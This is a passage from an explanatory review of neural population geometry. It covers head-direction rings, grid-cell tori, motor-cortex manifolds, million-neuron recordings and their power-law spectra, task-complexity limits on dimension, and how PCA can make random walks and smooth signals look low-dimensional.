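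*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* (2019) also found the ring, using a separate analysis of published mouse recordings, again in both waking and REM sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) found a similar ring in the postsubiculum, a cortical part of the same system, and recovered the tuning of fast-spiking cells there from the position of the other cells on the ring. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (2026) describes how, in fruit flies, a peak of activity moves smoothly among neurons as the fly turns. When experimenters make the visual scene disagree with the fly's own motion, the peak may follow partway, jump or become unstable, so outside input can evidently override the attractor.

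### The grid-cell torus

A grid cell fires whenever an animal reaches any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, have patterns of the same size and orientation but shifted relative to one another. If the animal moves by one step of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The floor therefore divides into identical rhombus-shaped tiles, and matching points on opposite edges of a tile correspond to the same population state. Gluing one pair of opposite edges makes a tube, and gluing the other pair joins its ends to form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut.

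A little algebra connects this surface to principal components. Approximate the firing rate of cell i, when the animal is at position p, by a sum of three waves:

r_i(p) ≈ c + Σ_k cos(q_k · (p − p_i)), k = 1, 2, 3

Here p_i is the cell's shift, c is a constant, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ point 0, 60 and 120 degrees from a common axis. Each cosine can be written as a weighted sum of cos(q_k · p) and sin(q_k · p), with weights set by p_i, just as the connection weights in the earlier ring network could be split. The module's activity is therefore a weighted mixture of six shared signals and fits in six linear dimensions. But because q₂ = q₁ + q₃, the two angles q₁ · p and q₃ · p determine all six signals. Each angle repeats after a full turn, so together they are the coordinates of a torus.

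Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for a torus using silicon probes that record from many sites at once. They recorded 7,671 units from three rats and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. They reduced each module's activity to its first six principal components, which held a particularly large fraction of the variance, and applied a method closely related to persistent homology. A torus has one connected piece, two independent ring-shaped holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed exactly this set of long-lived features in an open arena, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

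The open-arena result alone is weak evidence about the circuit, because cells with perfectly regular grids of the same size would form a torus whatever caused their firing. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that either a continuous attractor or inputs passed forward from other regions could produce the torus, so they tested conditions in which the two explanations predict different results. On a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, the hexagonal patterns of individual cells became distorted, but the torus remained. Maps of where each cell fired on the torus had an average correlation of 0.79 between the two environments, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's actual position did.

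The torus also appeared in five of six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module showed no torus in either stage, perhaps because it had only 72 usable cells. In another, the torus was visible during slow-wave sleep only when the analysis was limited to 69 cells that fired in bursts. The researchers had classified the cells by their firing patterns in the arena, without using the sleep data, which reduces the concern that they picked a subset to fit the result after the full population failed the test.

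*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports recordings from head-fixed mice running on a wheel. The mice could move only forwards or backwards, yet the activity of their grid cells still traced out a two-dimensional torus. The activity had more dimensions than the movement, which is hard to explain if the movement determines the activity's shape.

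The exact mechanism behind the torus remains unresolved. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) used real data and a simple model to show that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making the torus appear. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus. Inferences about wiring from the torus should also account for spike timing.

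### Why a prediction counts for more

Finding that a few principal components hold most of the variance in a recording is weak evidence of low-dimensional dynamics, because the result would be unsurprising without them. Experimenters smooth firing rates over time and average them over trials, which removes variation. The animal may repeat a few stereotyped movements, or the neurons may share an input that rises and falls. Any of these can concentrate the variance in a few components, even if the circuit's state does not evolve according to a rule in a few variables.

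The ring and torus predictions could easily have failed, because the data could have formed a solid blob, a sphere or a ring with extra loops. The researchers had no threshold of explained variance that they could adjust to get the expected result. Bending does not change topology, so the predictions did not depend on the details of tuning that inflate the embedding dimension. The theory also predicted the same shape in other conditions, such as sleep.

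A recognisable shape in neural activity is less impressive when it only matches the animal's surroundings, as it did in *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus*. Nakai, Kitanishi and Mizuseki (2024) analysed 302 neurons from the rat hippocampus and 282 from the subiculum, which receives hippocampal output, pooled over sessions in a T-maze. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a given distance of a point grows roughly as that distance to the power d. They used this growth to estimate the activity's intrinsic dimension, which was about three in the hippocampus and five in the subiculum. Plotted in three dimensions, the activity formed a figure of eight, like the rats' route through the maze, and in an open square arena it formed a square.

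Any population whose firing varies smoothly with location could give this result, even one with no internal dynamics. A torus is harder to explain this way, because the floor of a room does not have that shape. Nakai and colleagues also found that the discarded dimensions helped them decode the rat's position. Using nine coordinates instead of three reduced the scatter of the errors by about 9% for the hippocampus and 31% for the subiculum.

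The ring and torus results are strong for reasons that also limit how far they generalise. Heading is a single angle and location has two coordinates, and theorists could predict the shapes because they already knew what these circuits track. Gardner and colleagues remark that few systems are better suited to this kind of analysis. These results are a good reason to expect low-dimensional attractors in circuits that store a few continuous quantities, but a much weaker reason to expect them in a circuit or artificial network that represents thousands of unrelated things.

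### Comparing tasks and individuals

No theory predicted what shape activity in motor cortex should have, but researchers can still test whether its leading dimensions stay the same when the task changes. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) implanted 96-channel arrays in the hand area of three macaques' motor cortex and recorded 45 to 91 units per session. In some sessions, the monkeys controlled a cursor with the wrist by pushing against a fixed support, moving freely or moving against a spring. In others, they squeezed a tube or picked up a ball and dropped it elsewhere. The activity of individual units differed considerably between tasks, with average correlations of only 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks.

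For each task, the team kept the first 12 principal components, which held about 73% of the variance. They compared the resulting subspaces using *principal angles*. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the best-matching pair of directions, one from each subspace, and the rest come from repeating the search at right angles to the pairs already found. The first three averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees. For a chance comparison, the researchers generated artificial data with the same patterns over time and across targets but without the real relationships between neurons. In those data, the first three angles were unlikely to fall below 31, 39 and 45 degrees. The subspace from one task captured 83% as much of another task's variance as that task's own subspace did, or roughly 61% of the total.

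Gallego and colleagues repeated the analysis on muscle activity to test whether similar movements explained the match. The muscle patterns aligned much less well across tasks than the neural ones. Artificial neurons built as weighted sums of muscle signals also had fewer dimensions than the real neurons and were less alike across tasks. This is good evidence that the neural similarity does not merely reflect similar muscle activity. Other shared features of the tasks could still contribute to it, since the wrist tasks had similarly arranged targets and the team never compared wrist tasks with grasping ones.

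The preserved dimensions also differed in how relevant they were to behaviour. The time-related components, which followed the same course in every trial regardless of task or target, explained more variance than the target-related ones. But two target-related components predicted muscle activity about half as well as all 12 components together, while the time-related ones were worse by a factor of about two and a half.

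An experiment in mice gave the opposite result, with the population using one subspace for reaching and another, at right angles to it, for walking on a treadmill. Gallego and colleagues find this unsurprising, because motor cortex is less directly involved in treadmill walking than in reaching. They may be right, but then the subspace is preserved only across related skilled movements, and nobody has shown how broad that group of movements is.

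Comparing individuals is also difficult because a given neuron in one monkey has no counterpart in another. In 2023, Mostafa Safaie and colleagues worked around this by reducing each animal's activity to a few latent variables and then finding the weighted combinations of them that matched best between animals. They compared animals of the same species, either monkeys or mice, that had learned the same task. After alignment, the latent variables followed similar trajectories, and a decoder trained on one animal could read out the movements of another. *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior*, an essay in The Transmitter by a researcher whose laboratory took part in this work, presents it as a way to separate a shared computation from the unique set of neurons that carries it out in each brain.

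The alignment makes that conclusion less secure. It finds the best available match, and the animals were receiving similar cues and making similar movements, which would make their neural activity alike to some extent even if the underlying circuits worked differently. The essay's other examples are stronger evidence. Grid cells show the same torus in different animals, and head-direction cells the same ring, even during sleep, when the animals are not performing the same task.

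### Manifolds as constraints on what a population can do

Some neuroscientists think these results reflect constraints on the population and are not only a convenient way to summarise data. In their 2025 review, Perich, Narain and Juan Gallego "posit that this structure arises as a result of neural manifolds". They use "manifold" to mean the states possible for a population under its constraints, so on this view those constraints cause the low-dimensional structure seen in a plot. They call the framework "crucial" for describing how the brain generates behaviour, but acknowledge that it still has conceptual gaps.

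The word "possible" makes this claim hard to support, because a recording contains only the states the population visited, and it may be able to reach others. Showing that those other states are unreachable, or at least hard to reach, requires changing the conditions or pushing the population away from its usual activity. Sleep provides a partial test for the ring and the torus, and states that stray from the ring return to it, as expected if the constraint is real. For motor cortex, Gallego and colleagues cite brain-computer interface experiments in which monkeys struggled to learn cursor control that required activity outside the existing manifold.

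The definition of a manifold is easier to meet when behaviour counts as one of the constraints. A population that merely copied a simple movement would have few possible states during that movement, so it would qualify as having a manifold. Only constraints inside the circuit, such as its connections, support the second premise of the inference to artificial networks.

Supporters also point to what the idea explains. In motor cortex, the same neurons are active when a monkey prepares a reach and when it makes one, so it is unclear why preparation does not move the arm. The essay in The Transmitter credits Matthew Kaufman and colleagues with an answer in 2014. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one rate goes up by ten spikes per second and the other goes down by ten, the population state has changed but the muscle receives the same signal. With more neurons,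 the population state can change in many directions that leave this signal the same, and preparatory activity can move along them without affecting the muscles until the reach begins. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) includes a related example from monkey prefrontal cortex, where Valerio Mante and colleagues found motion, colour and the animal's choice represented in one low-dimensional space.

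Kaufman's explanation depends on how directions in state space relate to the muscles, so it would still work if the population used fifty dimensions instead of ten. Much of what neuroscientists have learned about movement from population analysis is compatible with the kind of high-dimensional activity later found in recordings from thousands of mouse neurons.

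## Recordings in which activity fills many dimensions

Most of the recordings that support the first premise came from dozens or hundreds of neurons. From 2019 onwards, several groups published recordings of thousands of neurons at once. In these, a few components still account for much of the variance, but a long series of weaker components remains even after the researchers have removed the noise.

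### 2,800 photographs, each shown twice

In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues published a study of the mouse's primary visual cortex that Fadanni and colleagues describe as a landmark. Stringer's team showed 2,800 photographs, for half a second each, to mice free to run on a floating ball, while a microscope tracked calcium signals from about 10,000 neurons. They then repeated all the photographs in the same order. They reduced each neuron's response to one number per showing, so each showing is a single point in state space. The experiment therefore tests how the responses to images are arranged in that space, not the rule by which the state changes from moment to moment.

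The second showing is there to separate signal from noise. Write the population's response to image s as r₁(s) = f(s) + ε₁ on the first showing and r₂(s) = f(s) + ε₂ on the second, with averages subtracted. Here f is the part that the image determines and ε is everything else. Ordinary principal component analysis measures the variance along an axis v by squaring the projection of a response onto it, which counts noise along with signal. *Cross-validated* principal component analysis finds the axes from the first showing and then multiplies the two projections:

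signal variance along v ≈ average over images of (v · r₁(s)) (v · r₂(s))

Because ε₂ is unrelated to ε₁, noise contributes about zero on average, so an axis that holds only noise scores close to zero. In simulations with realistic noise, this method recovered the true spectrum, while the ordinary method overestimated the leading variances and did not recover the pattern in the remaining ones.

That pattern was a power law in which the variance along the nth axis fell roughly as 1/n. Schmutz and colleagues give the exponent as 1.04. If the 1/n rule held exactly over 2,800 axes, the first axis would hold 12% of the variance, the first ten 34% and the first hundred 61%, and it would take about 1,200 axes to reach 90%. Four axes were enough to reach 90% in the ring network described earlier, which had an exponent of 2.

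The 1/n pattern persisted after the researchers removed the photographs' own power-law spectrum, which could otherwise have explained it. It also persisted when they merged pairs of recordings to give nearly 20,000 neurons, with an average exponent of 0.99. The later axes separated the images by progressively finer features.

There is less evidence from other species. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in macaques, but from only 166 neurons, and acknowledges that larger recordings are needed. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* notes that earlier studies of covariance in human and monkey visual cortex mostly used it to reduce dimensionality. Researchers who keep only the leading components cannot discover a long tail. The tail is also hard to measure well, particularly when a data set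 has more neurons than trials. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* develops new estimators for this problem.

### Why the spectrum cannot fall much more slowly

Stringer's group also proved that a code cannot be smooth if its spectrum falls more slowly than the one they measured. In a smooth code, a small change to the image makes only a small change to the response. A rough version of the argument uses the waves from the earlier discussion of tuning curves.

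Suppose that the stimuli vary along D continuous quantities and that the principal axes are waves over those quantities. A wave of frequency m that has variance λ changes at a rate whose mean square is proportional to m²λ, so fine waves matter much more for sensitivity than for variance. The number of waves with frequency up to m grows like m^D, so the nth axis has a frequency of about n^(1/D). If the variances fall as n^(−α), the population's total sensitivity to small changes is proportional to

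Σ n^(2/D) · n^(−α)

This sum is finite only if α > 1 + 2/D. Below that limit the finest waves dominate, and two nearly identical stimuli can produce very different responses. For a single variable (D = 1) the exponent must exceed 3, and the limit approaches 1 as D grows. The theory therefore predicts steeper spectra for simpler sets of stimuli, and further experiments confirmed this.

The limit applies only to smooth codes. The ring network has one intrinsic dimension and an exponent of 2, which is below the limit of 3. Its exponent can be this low because its units jump between off and on, so its code is not smooth.

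The inequality also gives a lower bound on D. If the visual cortex responds smoothly and its exponent really is 1.04, then D must be greater than 50. Fewer latent variables would be needed if neurons responded abruptly, but under the formula that Schmutz and colleagues conjecture, the number is still 26 even when every neuron acts as a switch. These figures are sensitive to the exponent (a value of 1.10 would lower the first from 50 to 20), and no finite recording can show how the spectrum behaves in the limit. Still, it is difficult to get a spectrum this flat from two or three latent variables.

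### Spontaneous activity and a million neurons

When a mouse sits in front of a blank screen, the experimenters have no stimulus to repeat. They can instead compare two sets of neurons at the same moment, using a method called *shared variance component analysis*. The description in *Dynamic neuronal ensembles encode burst-suppression revealed by cortex-wide optical-electrical interfaces* has four steps:

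1. Divide the neurons into two sets in a checkerboard pattern, so that light from a neuron in one set is less likely to contaminate the signal of a neuron in the other.
2. Divide the recording into training and test periods.
3. In the training periods, find pairs of directions, one for each set of neurons, along which the two sets vary together most strongly.
4. In the test periods, measure how much the two sets still vary together along those directions, and keep a component only if the result is well above what shuffled data give.

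Noise private to one neuron cannot make the two sets of neurons vary together, and a chance match in the training periods is unlikely to recur in the test periods, so the test picks out activity that neurons share. The animal need not use this activity, because a slow change in arousal would pass the test as easily as a computation would.

A companion study by Stringer's group, also from 2019, linked spontaneous activity across the mouse brain to the animals' behaviour. Schmutz and colleagues give the exponent for this activity as 1.14, so it also has a long tail. They also cite a 2021 study by Frederic Lanore and colleagues, who recorded granule cell axons in the cerebellum and reported high-dimensional activity. Long tails are therefore not limited to vision or to the cortex.

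The largest recordings come from Manley, Lu and colleagues, in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling* (2024). They used light beads microscopy, which sends spots of light to different depths in such quick succession that it captures the whole depth of the imaged tissue almost at once. The technique can record about a million neurons roughly twice a second, in a volume of cortex about 5.4 by 6 by 0.5 millimetres. That would be too slow to capture the rotations seen in motor cortex, which last a fraction of a second.

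Manley and colleagues ran shared variance component analysis on samples of increasing size from their recordings, a procedure they have published as the software package *scaling_analysis*. The number of reliable dimensions grew with the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions, which were related to the animals' behaviour. The rest was spread over the growing number of remaining dimensions, which had no immediate link to behaviour. The activity patterns in these remaining dimensions were fine-grained but extended across the cortex.

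Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* overstates this result by presenting it as proof that limited technology had misled neuroscientists about the brain. Sixteen dimensions held half of the variance, which is not very different from the motor cortex result, where two or three planes held 50–70%. A low-dimensional account of the activity most closely tied to behaviour is therefore still possible. The new finding is that the remaining variance contains reliable structure, though nobody yet knows what most of it does.

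### Growth that depends on the measure

Other researchers have found that dimension hardly depends on the number of neurons. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* reports that dimension stays the same in random subsets of neurons from the zebrafish brain, and confirms this in mouse data that include recordings by Stringer's group. The paper compares this result with that of Manley and colleagues and emphasises the differences in method. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026) extrapolates from recordings with several probes and finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

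Such results can coexist. If a spectrum falls exactly as n^(−1.14), the exponent for spontaneous activity, its eigenvalues sum to about 7.73 and their squares to about 1.44, so the participation ratio can never exceed 7.73²/1.44, or about 41, however many axes there are. The number of reliable components has no such limit. It rises as the sample grows, because weak shared patterns then stand out better from the noise, but each new pattern adds almost nothing to the participation ratio. "Unbounded" therefore fairly describes the count, but not necessarily every measure of dimension.

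Noise can also increase the number of dimensions as more neurons are recorded. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, distinguish the raw covariance of a population from the part that neurons share. A neuron that varies independently of all the others adds a dimension to the raw covariance but not to the shared part. Such independent noise is less likely to explain the growth that Manley and colleagues found, because their method counts only shared activity.

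### Predicting one set of neurons from another

A long tail might still come from a few latent variables, if individual neurons transform them nonlinearly. Schmutz and colleagues tested this on new recordings from three mice. They imaged about 19,000 neurons per session in ten sessions: three with drifting gratings (moving stripes), three with natural images and four with a blank screen.

Their method, the *Neural Cross-Encoder*, predicts the activity of 1,000 target neurons from 500 source neurons. A small neural network with three layers compresses the source activity into d latent variables, z. The prediction for the targets is then

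b = φ(Uz + c) + r

where U holds the weight of each latent variable on each target neuron, c sets each neuron's threshold and r its baseline. The function φ is zero for negative inputs and raises positive ones to a power that the model learns from the data. Because only this one simple nonlinearity follows z, d estimates the embedding dimension of the neurons' *inputs*, as explained earlier.

The model never predicts a neuron from itself, which removes variability private to that neuron. For gratings and images, it also predicts the targets' response on one showing from the sources' response on another, which removes fluctuations that neurons share but that the stimulus did not cause. The blank-screen sessions have no repeats, so the model instead predicts the targets at one moment from 1.2 seconds of source activity. Schmutz and colleagues increased d until the model reached 95% of the explainable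 variance, which they define as the most that any of their models explained. They also fitted a linear model with the same kind of bottleneck for comparison.

| Condition | Latent variables, Neural Cross-Encoder | Latent variables, linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Spontaneous activity | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

The grating result is the clearest success for low-dimensional latent variables. A nonlinear read-out more than halved the number of dimensions. The latent variables resembled the sine and cosine of the stimulus angle, as expected if each neuron applied a threshold to a smooth function of direction.

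Natural images gave the opposite result. In one example session, eight latent variables captured about 55% of the explainable variance, 32 captured about 91% and 64 about 95%. The linear model's figure of 48.0 is lower because the model explained less of the variance overall and so stopped improving sooner, which means the lower figure does not indicate better performance.

Schmutz and colleagues conclude that a few latent variables, transformed by individual neurons, explain the high-dimensional activity that researchers have measured in the absence of a stimulus. Their results for spontaneous activity support this less than their results for gratings do. The linear model needed only 7.5 dimensions, so by the 95% criterion the spontaneous activity of 1,000 neurons was not high-dimensional, and the nonlinearity had little left to explain. By their own formula, seven latent variables with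 random weights should also give an exponent of about 1.17 if neurons are switches and 1.5 if they are rectified linear units, both steeper than the measured 1.14. The last 5% of the variance, which the criterion ignores, may therefore involve many more latent variables. They also fitted separate models with four latent variables to the spontaneous activity, and most of these variables tracked the mouse's running speed, in one case with a correlation of −0.87.

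The paper describes several limits. A session lasts at most three and a half hours and yields only a few thousand training examples, so the fitting can get stuck on a poor solution. Models with a few latent variables failed to predict responses to natural images, but a larger data set or another type of model might succeed with as few. The estimates for gratings and images also describe only a minority of neurons, which the team selected because they responded reliably. In a typical recording of 22,000 neurons, the stimulus accounted for 49% of the variance in the best thousand and only 3% in the 10,000th.

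### Two estimates for natural images

In 2026, Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed the recordings by Stringer's group to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the activity, which a power-law spectrum does not determine.

Their estimator centres a cloud of points and rescales each point to lie at distance 1 from the centre. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so nearly all pairs of points are about √2 apart. In few dimensions, the distances vary widely. The share of pairs within a distance r therefore rises gradually with r when the dimension is low and abruptly when it is high, and fitting this curve gives an estimate of the dimension. Because curvature inflates the estimate, the researchers apply the method to small neighbourhoods, discard those that are visibly curved or fit badly, and take the most common value among the rest.

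For one mouse, two recordings with 2,800 images gave best estimates of the dimension of 215 and 189, with most local estimates between about 110 and 245. Fadanni and colleagues summarise this as a dimension of about 150, close to the participation ratio of about 140. They detected no curvature and conclude that the surface is high-dimensional and roughly flat, not low-dimensional and folded. The claim that it is roughly flat is less secure, because 2,800 points are very sparse in a space of 150 dimensions, and even a small neighbourhood may stretch across any folds. The method also assumes a smooth, well-sampled surface, and on artificial data with a strongly nonlinear embedding it gave a dimension of about 17 when the true value was 40.

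Neither group found a small set of variables behind the responses to natural images. Their estimates conflict if taken literally, because if 94 latent variables determine the inputs to the neurons, the neurons' activity cannot trace a surface with an intrinsic dimension of 189. However, the two groups measured different things in different data. Schmutz and colleagues counted the axes needed for 95% of what their best model could predict in 1,000 neurons. Fadanni and colleagues kept 99% of the stimulus-related variance in about 10,000 neurons, and any noise within the retained dimensions could still raise their estimate.

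They seem further apart on gratings. Fadanni and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 12 and see no evidence of a truly low-dimensional organisation even for such simple stimuli. But the gratings differed only in their direction of drift, so noiseless responses would trace a closed loop, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The experiment used 32 directions, 11.25 degrees apart, and showed each one 117 times. A neighbourhood of about a hundred points could therefore consist largely of responses to the same grating, and the estimator would then be measuring how those responses vary from trial to trial. Schmutz and colleagues removed that variation by comparing different showings of the same stimulus, so their figure of 5.5 is probably the better guide, though it is still more than the two axes a flat circle needs.

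Both methods give much higher values for photographs than for gratings. The values are about 94 and 5.5 for the inputs, and roughly 200 and 12 for the intrinsic dimension. Both conditions used the same kind of animal and cortical area, so neither measure is a fixed property of the mouse visual cortex.

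## Whether low dimension comes from the circuit, the task or the analysis

The second premise of the inference is that low-dimensional activity reflects how a circuit computes. The mouse recordings give a reason to doubt this, because the inputs to one area of visual cortex had about 5 dimensions when the animals watched gratings and about 94 when they saw photographs. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021) mentions low-dimensional experiments and structured connections within the network as possible sources of low dimension. The method of analysis is another possible source. Several of these causes can operate at once, so it is hard to attribute low dimension to the circuit when a simple task or a smooth signal would produce it anyway.

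### How many dimensions a task allows

*On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) surveyed 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys. None of the analyses kept more than 12 dimensions, although some recordings covered hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli suspected that the dimension was low because the tasks were simple. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea into a theorem and tested it on monkeys.

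Suppose a monkey repeats the same reach many times and the experimenters average its neural activity. If the reach lasts a time T and the population's activity takes a time τ to change appreciably, the trajectory can turn in a new direction only about T/τ times, which limits how many dimensions it can visit. If the monkey reaches in all directions, the same argument applies to the angle of the reach. The full range is 2π radians, and activity stays similar over an angle Δ, roughly the width of a typical neuron's tuning curve.

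For a task with K parameters, such as time and angle, this gives a cap that Gao and colleagues call the *neural task complexity*:

NTC = (2/π)^(K/2) × (L₁/λ₁) × … × (L_K/λ_K)

Here L_k is the range of the kth parameter, and λ_k is the distance over which activity stays similar as that parameter changes. They prove that

D ≤ min(M, NTC)

where D is the participation ratio and M is the number of recorded neurons.

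To test the theorem, they used recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys that reached to eight targets. The reaches lasted 600 milliseconds on average. In monkey H, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians (about 104 degrees), so

NTC = (2/π) × (600/126) × (2π/1.82) ≈ 10.5

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
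| Measured participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Gao and colleagues found that the measured dimension was close to the cap, and conclude that a simple task and smooth activity are enough to explain it. Recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would not take the dimension above the cap, provided the other neurons' activity is about as smooth. If the dimension had been close to the number of recorded neurons and far below the cap, the obvious remedy would have been to record more neurons. If it had been far below both, something in the circuit beyond smoothness would have been limiting it.

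They could not make the task harder after the experiment, so they analysed smaller parts of it: stretches of 100 to 600 milliseconds at a fixed angle, and all the angles at a fixed moment. As the theory predicts, the dimension rose with the size of the part and stayed close to the cap. It hardly changed when they discarded two-thirds of monkey H's neurons or half of monkey G's.

This is strong evidence that the number of neurons did not limit the dimension, but the circuit may still have limited it to some extent. Monkey G's activity filled only about half of the available dimensions. Also, the task sets only the ranges L in the formula. The distances λ come from the neurons, and the theory does not explain why their activity changes so slowly. The cause could be the wiring, slow inputs, the arm's movement or how the experimenters smoothed the firing rates.

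Humphries shows that measured dimension can depend strongly on the time step used in the analysis. In a recording of 95 neurons from the motor system of *Aplysia*, a sea slug, he needed fewer components to explain 80% or 90% of the variance as he lengthened the time step. Neurons rarely fire at precisely the same time, but with longer steps, looser coincidences also count as shared activity.

Activity can have far fewer dimensions than the theorem's cap, so the theorem is not circular. Gao and colleagues describe a fast circuit that amplifies a few patterns and suppresses the rest, so its dimension stays low however long the recording lasts. A random smooth surface with no other structure reaches the cap. Motor cortex activity during this task was therefore closer to a random smooth surface than its low dimension might suggest.

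Tasks with a much higher cap would be more informative. With the smoothness measured in these monkeys, each additional angle multiplies the cap by about 2.7, so ten more would multiply it by about 20,000. If activity still had only a few dimensions during such a task, the task's simplicity could not explain it.

For a set of separate stimuli, the cap on dimension is the number of stimuli. The 2,800 photographs shown to mice therefore allowed up to 2,800 dimensions. The participation ratio was about 140, far below both that cap and the roughly 10,000 recorded neurons, so something else must have limited it. One candidate is the similarity between photographs, which this simple version of the cap ignores.

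### Why a few neurons can be enough

Even if a recording gives the right number of dimensions, it might distort the shape of the activity, because it includes only a tiny fraction of the relevant neurons. Gao and colleagues compare such a recording to a shadow. For example, the activity of three neurons traces a curve in a space with one axis per neuron, and recording only two of them gives the curve's shadow on two axes. If the curve runs at an angle to all three axes, any such shadow looks much like the original. But if it runs mostly along one neuron's axis, a recording that misses this neuron loses most of the shape.

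Mathematicians have a detailed theory of *random projections*, the shadows that an object casts on randomly chosen subspaces. If neural activity has no special alignment with individual neurons, recording a random sample of neurons is almost the same as taking a random projection. The theory then says that it is enough to record

M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

neurons, where ε is the largest fractional error in the distances between states, N is the number of neurons in the region, and the c's are constants. The logarithms explain why small recordings can work. A region of a billion neurons has a thousand times as many as a region of a million, but log N is only 1.5 times as large.

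The formula predicts that the number of neurons needed for a fixed error rises linearly with the logarithm of the trajectory's duration. Gao and colleagues checked this by treating all their recorded neurons as the whole population and drawing random samples from them. Straight lines fitted well, with R² between 0.83 and 0.98. This supports the assumption about alignment, but the two recorded populations had only 109 and 42 neurons, and the test assumes that the millions of unrecorded neurons are similar to the recorded ones.

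They also predicted that for a harder task, in which a monkey reaches to points all over a sphere, the cap would be about 25 dimensions and an error of 20% would require about 300 neurons. The estimate covers only activity averaged over repeated trials within one fairly uniform region. It excludes the spontaneous activity in which Manley and colleagues kept finding more dimensions as they added neurons, because spontaneous activity has no repeated trials to average.

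### A random walk that looks low-dimensional

Principal component analysis can make activity look low-dimensional even when no rule in a few variables governs it. Take a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions and move it 1,000 times, each time by a small random step. Nothing guides the point, and no direction is special. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, ran this simulation and proved that, for long walks in far more dimensions than steps, the kth principal component holds a share of the variance equal to

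6/(π²k²)

The first component therefore holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Three components pass the common 80% threshold, and 12 reach 95%. The participation ratio is

1 / [(36/π⁴) × (1 + 1/2⁴ + 1/3⁴ + …)] = 1 / [(36/π⁴) × (π⁴/90)] = 2.5

so a walk through thousands of dimensions has a lower participation ratio than the ring network's outputs.

This happens because position in a random walk is the running total of the steps. Random steps contain slow and fast fluctuations in equal measure, but when the steps are added up, slow fluctuations accumulate and fast ones mostly cancel. A fluctuation that completes k half-cycles during the walk has an amplitude proportional to 1/k in the total, and so a variance proportional to 1/k². With so many dimensions, fluctuations of different speeds point in almost perpendicular directions, and principal component analysis gives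 each its own axis.

The resulting plots also look orderly. The position along the kth axis at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n), so the first two components trace a parabola when plotted against each other. A researcher could easily mistake this curve for the product of a simple rule.

Researchers often make two-dimensional plots of the path an artificial network's weights take during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the random walk with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. A simple-looking plot is therefore weak evidence that the training is simple.

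The result only partly applies to brain recordings. If something pulls the point back towards a centre, the walk eventually settles at a roughly constant distance from it, and the variance spreads more evenly over the components. The illusion is therefore strongest when the recording length, T, is short compared with the time over which activity stays similar, τ. The ratio T/τ also limits the dimension in the theory of task complexity. Averaging over trials reduces the illusion too, because independent random walks on different trials would largely cancel. The reaching trajectories remained after averaging, so they cannot simply be random walks.

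Smooth signals can be misleading even when they repeat from trial to trial. Shinn described "phantom oscillations" in 2023, and Dyer and Kording (2023) explain them in a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. If signals are smooth and shifted in time relative to one another, principal component analysis produces oscillating components, even if none of the signals oscillates. The wave-shaped principal axes of the ring network arose in much the same way.

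Dyer and Kording also show that data sets with very different structures can have the same principal components. Their three examples are a single cloud of points, several separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur. They advise understanding a method's assumptions before interpreting its pictures, because any result is compatible with many different underlying structures.

### Are the rotations in motor cortex an artefact?

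Churchland and colleagues used a method called jPCA to find rotations in monkey motor cortex. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* that these rotations reflect little more than the order in which neurons fire. If one neuron's firing rate follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting the two against each other gives a circle, which shows only that one neuron lags behind the other.

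They reanalysed 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach from Churchland's data. When they sorted the neurons by the average time of their peak rates, a wave of activity ran through the population, and the neurons peaked in roughly the same order during individual reaches. They then divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the three groups' average rates against one another. This gave curved paths much like the published rotations, without using jPCA.

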